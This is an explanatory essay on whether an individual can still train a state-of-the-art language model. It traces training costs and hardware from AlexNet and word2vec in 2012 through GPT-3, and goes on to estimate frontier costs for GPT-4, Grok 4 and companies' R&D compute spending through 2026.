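# Can One Person Build a State-of-the-Art Language Model? Costs and Access from 2012 to 2026

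## What building a language model involves, and what counts as doing it alone

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It can write answers, essays and computer code by choosing a piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. The predictions depend on numbers inside the model, which researchers call parameters or weights. Models have from millions to more than a trillion of them. A training program sets these numbers at random, then adjusts them until the predictions fit a large collection of text.

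In the early 2010s, one or two researchers with a desktop computer could set a record in machine learning, the field that includes language models. In 2026, the strongest language models come from companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Whether one person can still build a state-of-the-art model depends partly on how much computing a model takes and what that computing costs. It also depends on what people mean by "state of the art" and "alone".

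### From web pages to a finished model

Building a language model begins with collecting text. Most developers start with the web, often with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages. Raw pages make poor training material, so developers clean them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how they strip out menus and boilerplate, delete duplicates so that the model does not memorise repeated passages, filter out hate speech, and give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books. Some filters wrongly discard text in dialects such as African American English.

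A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a word or part of one. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

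Someone working alone can skip most of this labour, because organisations now give away cleaned text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released a collection of 15 trillion tokens in 2024, according to *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published all the text used to train its Olmo 3 models, along with a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

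Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest stage. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training on billions or trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

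Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case examples of good answers. They may then train it to favour the answers that people prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that produced correct ones. Finally, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. If the questions have leaked into the training text, the model can score well from memory, so some testers keep their questions private.

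In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a calendar for one model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on H100s, which are GPUs made by Nvidia. A GPU is a chip, first designed for computer graphics, that does many calculations at once.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | Tokens | H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
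| Further training on selected text, much of it mathematics and code | 100 billion in each of two runs | 512 per run | about 1.5 days |
| Training on long documents | 100 billion | 1,024 | about 1 day |
| Post-training | (several datasets) | varied | about 9 days |

The whole sequence took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining accounts for most of the cost. Post-training takes less computing but more trial and error. The team ran its stages several times with different settings because there is little theory to guide the choice. The 56 days exclude most of the research, which the team had done beforehand on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

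### How much arithmetic a model takes

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple approximation gives the total:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those only the parameters in use count.

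The example has 20 tokens for every parameter, a ratio from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, and concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It performed better than Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

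At 20 tokens per parameter, doubling a model's size also doubles its training text, so the compute quadruples. But this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a given amount of *training* compute. A company that expects millions of users has a reason to train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such models are expensive to make despite their size, which matters a lot to anyone hoping to compete with them.

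### What the arithmetic costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert compute into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. For an H100, this is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ at the numerical precision most often used in training. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

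Utilisation varies a lot. Olmo 3 reached 41% to 43%, while Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining at the companies they studied. Prices vary too. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so a person renting a few chips may well pay closer to the advertised price. Prices also sometimes rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

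At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model would take 84 hours. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that costs about $230. Eight H100s would finish overnight for the same total cost. At the advertised price, the total is about $300. Halving the utilisation would double both the time and the cost.

These formulas match real runs fairly well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 790 chip-hours on chips of the same generation as the H100. The formulas give about 740 at the speed measured in the paper. They are less accurate for large runs. For the main pretraining of Olmo 3, they give about 720,000 H100-hours, but the published calendar adds up to about 980,000, partly because it includes restarts after crashes.

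A larger omission is everything before the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 10% to 23% of what three AI companies spent on R&D compute, which also covers experiments, data generation and unreleased models. An individual can avoid some of this expense by copying published recipes, but probably not all.

An individual budget here means $1,000 to $100,000 for a project, roughly from the price of a good laptop to a sum that most people would need savings or a loan to cover. At 40% utilisation, $2.74 an hour and 20 tokens per parameter, with no failed attempts, $1,000 pays for a model of about 2 billion parameters and $100,000 for one of about 21 billion. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is less than half the size of the $100,000 model, but training it would cost about $1.4 million at the same utilisation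 and hourly price because it used 15 trillion tokens.

### Four senses of "state of the art"

The state of the art is the best result known at a given time, but the term means little without specifying the task and the models being compared.

In its most demanding sense, "state-of-the-art" means best overall. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models on this index, with a score of 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*).

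In a second sense, a state-of-the-art model is the best of those with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index in late October, the best model overall scored 58 and the best in the open-weights group, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights, so the best model a person could download was at least 12 points behind the overall leader. Some models in this group are fully open, with their training data and code also published.

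People also use "state-of-the-art" for the best model of a given size or cost. Ettinger and colleagues use it in a narrower sense for Olmo 3, comparing it with other fully open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The claim is fair, but Olmo 3 can still lose to models outside that group. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the best Olmo 3 model scored 57.5, while Qwen 3 32B, an open-weights model of the same size, scored 67.3. Cost can mean the cost of training a model or of running it, and the best model overall may be expensive both to train and to run. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most expensive of 73 models to run on the index, at $26.54 per task.

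Finally, a model can be the best on one task. The Olmo model that lost to Qwen on science questions beat all nine models in the same comparison on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. With enough benchmarks to choose from, many models are the best at something, so a record on one benchmark is about as important as the task it measures.

### Four degrees of working alone

"On one's own" is just as elastic. It can describe at least four arrangements:

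- A person trains a model from random weights and pays for the computing. This is the strictest meaning, and the only one in which the individual budget limits the whole project.
- A person trains a model from random weights on computing that a company, university or public programme has donated. Skill and time still come from one individual, but somebody else decides whether the project happens.
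- A person belongs to a volunteer group that shares the work and perhaps the computing. The result is independent of the large companies without being one person's.
- A person works alone but starts from weights that someone else trained.

Starting from existing weights saves the most time. Van Duijn and colleagues write that fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours, while pretraining a large commercial model may take months. Some methods freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. But in the research van Duijn and colleagues review, moving to a larger pretrained model improved results more than collecting extra fine-tuning data did, so the quality of the finished model depends heavily on what another organisation chose to release.

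Combining the two sets of meanings gives sixteen versions of the question, and the answer is not the same for all of them. Nobody with an individual budget can train the best model overall from random weights. Denain and Wu cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, which is 5,000 times the upper limit of that budget. Donated computing removes the personal expense, but the person still has to find a donor who can give that much.

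Building the best model for one task from someone else's weights is a far more realistic aim. Van Duijn and colleagues write that fine-tuning often lets a small model outperform larger general ones on a specific task. Training the best model of a given size from scratch is somewhere in between in difficulty. The Llama 3 calculation already puts this out of one person's reach at 8 billion parameters, but it may be possible at much smaller sizes, or in a contest where everyone has the same budget of a few hundred dollars.

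The oddest combination is the best open-weights model, built on existing weights. Someone who downloads the current leader and improves it slightly has, strictly speaking, produced the new leader. Whether that person built a state-of-the-art model depends mostly on what "built" means, since someone else did nearly all of the computing.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these versions of the question. Training records that researchers published between 2012 and 2020 show what hardware and how much time a record result once took. Cost estimates for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, show how far the cost now exceeds an individual's budget, although outsiders have to guess at some of the inputs. Small-budget experiments fix the money or the hardware in advance and show what can be done within that limit. Reports of actual projects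 can prove that something is possible, but people seldom write up the projects they abandon. Trend measurements show how fast the cost of a given level of ability falls, but not whether individuals are catching up, because the best models keep improving. Publication counts and surveys show who still takes part in the research, but reveal less about why others stopped. Economic arguments address whether a few companies will keep control of the strongest models, and they are only as reliable as their assumptions about costs and competition.

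## Published training records, 2012 to 2020: what record results used to need

The table covers nine well-known results from 2012 to 2020. AlexNet and fast.ai's ImageNet entry recognise images, and the other seven process text. SHA-RNN fell slightly short of a record, but it shows how close one person could still get in 2019.

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the cost of renting the hardware to train the Transformer, BERT and GPT-2. The low end of each range uses the price of machines that the provider can take back at any time, and the high end uses the ordinary hourly rate. Most FLOP figures marked "est." assume six operations per parameter per token. The AlexNet figure counts images instead of tokens, the word2vec figure uses its developers' formula for training effort, and the GPT-2 figure is based on chip time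 because OpenAI did not publish the number of training tokens.

| Result | People | Hardware | Training time | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3, University of Toronto | 2 GTX 580 graphics cards | 5 to 6 days | 5 × 10¹⁷ (est.) | about $1,000 to buy the cards |
| word2vec, largest model (2013) | 4, Google | about 125 processor cores | 2.5 days | 8 × 10¹⁵ (est.) | not published |
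| Transformer, larger model (2017) | 8, mostly at Google | 8 P100 GPUs | 3.5 days | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | $289 to $981 |
| ULMFiT (2018) | 2, fast.ai and NUI Galway | not published | not published | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ per pass through the text (est.) | not published |
| fast.ai's ImageNet entry (2018) | a study group | 8 V100 GPUs | 3 hours | not published | $25 |
| BERT (2018) | 4, Google | 16 TPU chips (smaller model) or 64 (larger) | 4 days | up to 2.7 × 10²⁰ for the larger model (est.) | $2,074 to $6,912 for the smaller model |
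| GPT-2 (2019) | 6, OpenAI | 32 TPU v3 chips | 7 days | roughly 10²¹ (est.) | $12,902 to $43,008 |
| SHA-RNN (2019) | 1, independent | 1 Titan V GPU | about 1 day | 7 × 10¹⁷ (est.) | about $20 to $70 to rent (est.) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 25, OpenAI | V100 GPUs, number not published | not published | 3 × 10²³ (est.) | about $4 million in hardware over the whole development |

### AlexNet and word2vec

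AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history for the Computer History Museum. The cards were GTX 580s, which cost about $500 each.

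A full training run made 90 passes through 1.2 million images and took five to six days. Recognising one image takes the network about 1.43 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times as many. The run therefore needed 3 × 1.43 billion × 1.2 million × 90, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation would do this in about 20 minutes, for less than a dollar at the October 2026 rental price. In 2012, the memory of the two graphics cards limited the size of the network, and so did the time the three researchers were willing to wait. Their experiments suggested that faster chips alone would improve the results.

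word2vec, which came out of Google the following year, gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. It learns them by predicting words from their neighbours, a much simpler task than writing text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested the vectors on analogies such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?" Their best model answered 65.6% correctly. It ran for two and a half days on about 125 processor cores, a number the team had to estimate because the data centre was doing other work on the same machines.

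A single processor trained a model in the same two and a half days, and that model scored 55.5%. The best earlier public vectors in the comparison scored 24.6% and came from a network that took about eight weeks to train on one processor. Most of the improvement therefore came from a simpler method, which one person could have afforded to run. The training text was harder to get than the hardware because it came from Google News.

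The Google team then released its code. According to *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases* (2013), one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day. Tomas Mikolov's doctoral thesis at Brno University of Technology held the record on a sentence-completion test, at 55.4%. Mikolov and colleagues then raised the record to 58.9% by adding a word2vec model trained on only 50 million words.

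### Shared data and published code

Small groups could compete partly because everyone trained on the same data. All entrants in the ImageNet competition had the same labelled photographs. WMT, a yearly workshop on machine translation, provided 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and a common test. The Penn Treebank supplied about 40,000 newspaper sentences for training software to analyse grammar. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), a Stanford team reported that training one model on the WMT pairs took 7 to 10 days. Google used the same pairs for the Transformer in 2017.

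With the data fixed, a richer group had less to spend its money on. Larger models tend to memorise their training examples, and AlexNet had this problem even with 1.2 million images. Extra text did not always help either. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Adding web text to the WMT data raised the German score from 29.3 to 29.8 but lowered the French score from 43.2 to 42.1.

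A better method could even make records cheaper. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models since. Earlier translation networks typically read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer relates all the words to one another at once, so a GPU can process them in parallel. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU on English to German after 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.36 with about 23 times as much computing. The larger Transformer reached 28.4 in three and a half days. Strubell and colleagues estimated that renting the hardware would have cost $41 to $140 for the smaller model and less than $1,000 for the larger one.

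Published code and data also let researchers build on each other's work. In 2017, Stephen Merity and colleagues published a language model called AWD-LSTM and a dataset of 103 million words from Wikipedia. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) used both in a method called ULMFiT. Jeremy Howard, of the teaching and research group fast.ai, developed the algorithm, and Sebastian Ruder ran the experiments.

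ULMFiT trains a language model on Wikipedia, continues training it on text from the task at hand, such as film reviews, and then trains it to classify that text. The last step adjusts the final layer first and brings in the earlier layers one at a time, so that the model keeps what it learned from Wikipedia. The method set records on six text classification tests and cut errors by 18% to 24% on most of them. On film reviews, the error rate fell from 5.9% to 4.6%. The model had only 24 million parameters, according to the podcast and newsletter Latent Space, which also reports that other researchers did not take the approach seriously at first. Howard and Ruder published their code and trained weights, so anyone could skip the Wikipedia training.

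In the same year, fast.ai entered DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to reach a fixed accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible. According to *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018), a study group that included part-time students decided ten days before the deadline to enter. They reached the required 93% accuracy on ImageNet in about three hours on one rented machine with eight GPUs. One of their tricks was to start training on small images and enlarge them later. Intel's entry took slightly longer on 128 machines. The $25 is the price of spare capacity, about a third of the ordinary rate, and Amazon had donated credits to pay for it.

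Google won the ImageNet speed contest with a time of about half an hour, on a cluster that outsiders could not use. Four months later, Howard and two others beat that time. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) reports that they used 128 rented GPUs and spent about $40. The slides for *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses* list Stanford's starting entry at 13 days. These records were for speed and cost at an accuracy that other networks had already reached, not for the highest accuracy. They showed that a small team could use a large amount of hardware well.

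### Computing that outsiders already lacked

Even when researchers could set a record with two graphics cards, some companies worked at a scale no individual could match. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens. An n-gram model counts how often short runs of words occur and predicts the next word from the counts. The arithmetic is simple, but two trillion tokens is more than a third of the amount used in Olmo 3's main pretraining in 2025. In 2012, the year of AlexNet, another Google team trained an image network on 16,000 processor cores.

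The gap was also wide in 2017, and whether one person could hold a record depended a great deal on the task. Eight GPUs were enough for the translation record. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware and energy for AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, cost $600,000 in 2017.

Some improvements to the Transformer were expensive too. In 2019, Google researchers used architecture search, in which a program tries many designs, to find a better translation model. Strubell and colleagues estimate that repeating the search would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's chips, or $0.9 million to $3.2 million on rented GPUs. The new design improved the English-to-German record by 0.1 BLEU.

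Researchers who used public datasets avoided another large expense, the cost of building them. Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford, started ImageNet in 2006 and finished it in 2009. She and her students collected pictures from the internet and eventually paid gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them, as Hsu recounts. Krizhevsky spent $1,000 on the graphics cards, but the project also depended on three years of other people's work and on software Nvidia had released in 2007 for running general programs on its chips.

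Five of the nine results in the table came from staff at Google or OpenAI, who had salaries, expert colleagues and machines for experiments. Without that support, an outsider might not have produced the same results, even when the training run was cheap. But a cheap training run at Google suggests that an outsider with the same idea could have afforded to test it. That stopped being true for the largest language models a few years later.

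### What the final training run leaves out

Researchers rarely report their failed attempts. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting AlexNet and retraining it. At five or six days per run, one computer could complete about 65 full runs in that year. Krizhevsky had the computer at home, so a failed run cost him little more than electricity, while someone renting the hardware would have paid for each run.

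The experiments published with a record-setting model can also use more computing than training the model itself. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, lists 18 variations on its smaller model, with changes to features such as width and number of layers. If each took about as long to train as the original smaller model, together they used the machine for nine days, compared with three and a half days for the larger model that set the record.

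The most complete account comes from Strubell and colleagues, who went through the logs of their own group's project to build LISA, a program that analyses the grammar and meaning of sentences. The paper on LISA won an award at a leading conference in 2018. Training the final model once took 120 GPU-hours, which would have cost $52 to $175 to rent. But over six months the researchers had started 4,789 training jobs, some of which crashed within minutes while others ran for up to nine days. Together the jobs used 27 years of GPU time, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running constantly for the whole project.

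Renting that much computing would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, or about 2,000 times the price of the final run. Electricity alone would have cost $9,870. One person could easily pay for LISA's final model, but the complete project exceeds even the top of an individual budget. LISA may not be typical, since a group that already has GPUs has little reason to limit its experiments. A person who had to pay for each experiment would probably run fewer and might end up with a worse model.

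For GPT-3, Cottier and colleagues assume that development took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. Researchers' pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four large models they studied, one of which was GPT-3. Published records of small projects also leave out researchers' pay, and the omission matters more there because a year of two researchers' time is worth far more than two graphics cards, even if neither researcher earns much.

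### When the break came

In early 2018, one person could still own the hardware needed to train a record-setting language model. ELMo, which improved the results on several major language tests that year, took two weeks to train on three GTX 1080s, graphics cards sold for playing video games. Strubell and colleagues estimated that renting equivalent hardware would have cost $433 to $1,472.

Google published BERT in October. The training program selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and made the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, about 30 times as many as Howard and Ruder used. BERT set records on 11 language tasks. On GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for an earlier OpenAI model.

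The larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, beat the smaller one on every task in GLUE. Training it took four days on 64 of Google's TPUs, which are chips designed for AI, so the hardware no longer fitted under a desk. At the rates that Strubell and colleagues used, this would cost between about $8,000 and $28,000. The real cost may be a quarter of that, because Google rented the chips in boards of four and those rates may be for a board rather than a chip.

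Google lessened the effect of this change by releasing the pretrained weights for free. Devlin and colleagues write that anyone who started from those weights could reproduce all the results in the paper in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU. From then on, a person could match a record on a particular task at home if a company had done the pretraining.

OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. Strubell and colleagues got the hardware details from the developers' comments on Reddit. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the training cost at about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. That is the top of Strubell and colleagues' range. Karpathy has since matched the model for about $73.

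An individual could afford $43,000, but that covers only a single training run with no mistakes. If experiments increased OpenAI's computing by the same factor that Cottier and colleagues assume for later models, the total cost would be between $52,000 and $172,000. GPT-2 was about the most that one rich and determined person could have paid for, and that person would also have needed to know what OpenAI's researchers knew.

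GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the computing hardware used to develop it cost about $4 million, counting only the share of the hardware's working life that OpenAI used up. Buying the machines would have cost far more. Even if the final training run used just a quarter of the computing, its share of the cost was about $1 million.

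Record-setting pretraining of general language models therefore moved out of an individual's reach in two steps. It became too large for a home computer during 2018, between ELMo and BERT, and too expensive for an individual between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Translation does not fit this timetable exactly. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* set the English-to-German record in June 2018 using 16 machines, but training took only 85 minutes, or about 23 machine-hours. The Transformer had taken 84 hours on one machine with older chips. Someone willing to wait longer could have used fewer than 16 machines.

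Merity (2019) tested how much one person could still do after the break. *Single Headed Attention RNN* describes SHA-RNN, a language model that updated the older AWD-LSTM design with a simple form of the Transformer's attention mechanism. Merity trained it in a small San Francisco apartment. *SHAQ* (2021), a later attempt to improve the model, identifies the hardware as a single Titan V GPU.

The test was enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. Models are scored by the average number of bits they need to encode each character, so lower is better. SHA-RNN reached 1.068 after about a day of training, while the best Transformer in the comparison reached 0.99. Merity acknowledged missing the record but pointed out that the score would have beaten many earlier Transformers. A simplified SHA-RNN scored 1.076 after only about 12.5 hours. One person with one GPU could get within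 8% of the best result on a small, fixed dataset. By then, though, companies had moved on to training on billions of words from books and the web, and SHA-RNN's result was much less relevant to that work.

### Warnings and replies

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the amount of computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. That summer, the Chinese company Tencent trained an ImageNet model in under seven minutes on 2,048 GPUs. Jack Clark of OpenAI commented that "advantages accrue to people with big computers".

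Howard had heard versions of this claim for 25 years and thought it had never been true. He argued that few of the field's important ideas had come from people with the biggest computers, and that anyone could now rent a large cluster by the hour. In his earlier post on DAWNBench, he had worried about people who no longer attempted advanced research because they lacked a room full of GPUs.

Howard had a good case about ideas, since ULMFiT had shown how useful pretraining and fine-tuning could be with a small model and a modest amount of text. But others could build on the same idea with more resources. Howard and Ruder expected better language models to improve their method, and two months after Howard's reply to Clark, BERT combined pretraining and fine-tuning with far more computing. Renting chips by the hour gives access only to people who can pay for the hours they need.

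In June 2019, Strubell and colleagues warned that the cost of computing kept researchers with good ideas from carrying them out. They also expected funding to become more unequal, because groups with successful results would attract more money for the next project. They considered renting hardware a poor remedy. Buying the hardware to develop LISA would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity, around half the top estimate for renting, and other projects could have used it afterwards. They proposed that governments fund a shared computing centre for academics. In *Green AI*, published the following month, Roy Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers to report the computing behind their results and to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy.

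Merity was more hopeful. He believed that a consumer machine can usually do what needed a cluster a year earlier, because people find more efficient methods once they know something is possible. He added that this was not guaranteed, because if researchers worked only on models that needed a cluster, only those models would improve. He also refused to rely on free cloud credits, since losing them would have stopped his work.

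GPT-3 appeared six months later. Repeating its training run exactly would take a single H100, a chip far more powerful than Merity's, about 25 years at 40% utilisation. Faster chips alone could not bring such a model to a home computer within several years. Merity's prediction could hold only if researchers found methods that made most of the training arithmetic unnecessary.

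## Estimates of what a frontier model costs now

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the number of tokens it was trained on, so anyone could estimate its training cost. Companies now usually keep these numbers secret, so most figures for the cost of a frontier model come from outsiders, who combine company announcements with the known speed and price of chips.

### How outsiders estimate a cost

Much of the current method comes from a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. They chose 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. They estimated costs from hardware prices and from cloud rental prices, and for four well-known models they also added up everything that went into development.

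As in the GPT-3 figure, the hardware estimate counts only the value that the chips lose during training, mostly because better chips reach the market. Cottier and colleagues set this loss at about 32% of the chip's value per year:

hardware cost = value of each chip at the start × chip-hours × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the value of each chip includes its share of the server and network. If that value is $40,000, each hour costs about $1.50 before electricity. Using this method, the team estimated that the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, the two highest figures for any model announced by then.

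A simpler method is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. This gave results about twice as high on average, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Someone working alone can seldom do either, so the rental price is the right one for an individual budget, and the same training run may cost that person twice what it costs a large company.

Cottier and colleagues added the cost of experiments and researchers for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Without company shares, the staff figure falls to between about a fifth and a third.

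The staff figures are the least certain. The team counted the people named in each paper, guessed how much of their time they had spent on the model, with a middle guess of 20%, and multiplied by typical pay of about $330,000 a year. Gemini's paper names 941 contributors, so a small change in the guess about their time would change the total a lot.

Estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to about $800 million, depending on what one counts. The $40 million covers the hardware and energy for the final training run. Hardware for the whole of development comes to about $90 million, which includes a guess about the number of experiments. Buying the machines would have cost about $800 million. A company that already has a data centre cares mostly about the smaller figures, but a newcomer who wants to own the hardware needs the $800 million up front.

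### How fast the cost is growing

Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5. Without the models trained on Google's TPUs, which Google does not sell and whose cost the team had to estimate, the rate was about 3. If growth continued at 2.4 times a year, the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

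Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives faster rates. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and that training cost has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Cost grows more slowly than compute because AI chips deliver more performance per dollar each year. Since 2023, that improvement has been about 49% a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, close to the growth rate for cost.

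The difference between growth of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year compounds. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, the cost would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 at the lower rate and about $4.7 billion at the higher rate. The two rates cover different years and different models. Cottier and colleagues included systems that play games or make images, while the 5-times figure covers only language models. Either rate describes the past reasonably well but is a poor way to estimate the cost of any particular model.

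### Grok 4, step by step

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing it took to train Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch's researchers started with what xAI had disclosed about training the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much more computing xAI used for Grok 4. They arrived at 246 million H100-hours. One H100 chip would need about 28,000 years to do that much work, and a cluster of 200,000 would need 51 days.

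They priced the hours at rental rates between $1.90 and $2.20. The middle estimate was $490 million, or about $1.99 an hour. They also tried the hardware method, which adds the value the chips lost during training to the cost of electricity, and again got $490 million. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. With allowances for networking, cooling and chips that seldom run at full power, the total is about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $25 million to $62 million, so the chips account for most of the cost.

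Both calculations use the same 246 million hours, so their agreement suggests that the price per hour is about right but does not test the number of hours, which is the uncertain part. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If xAI used half as many hours, both methods would give about $245 million.

Either figure is thousands of times what an individual can spend. At 40% utilisation, 246 million H100-hours is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3.

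### What the price of a final run leaves out

The $490 million covers one successful training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up only 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three companies, MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

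| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, to allow for the time between training and release. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

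By these numbers, companies spend 4 to 10 times as much on R&D compute as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a lower factor, but theirs was for developing a single model. A company's R&D spending also covers research that will go into later models, or into none. Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million by ten would therefore overstate what Grok 4 cost, though someone with $490 million and no earlier research could not have built it.

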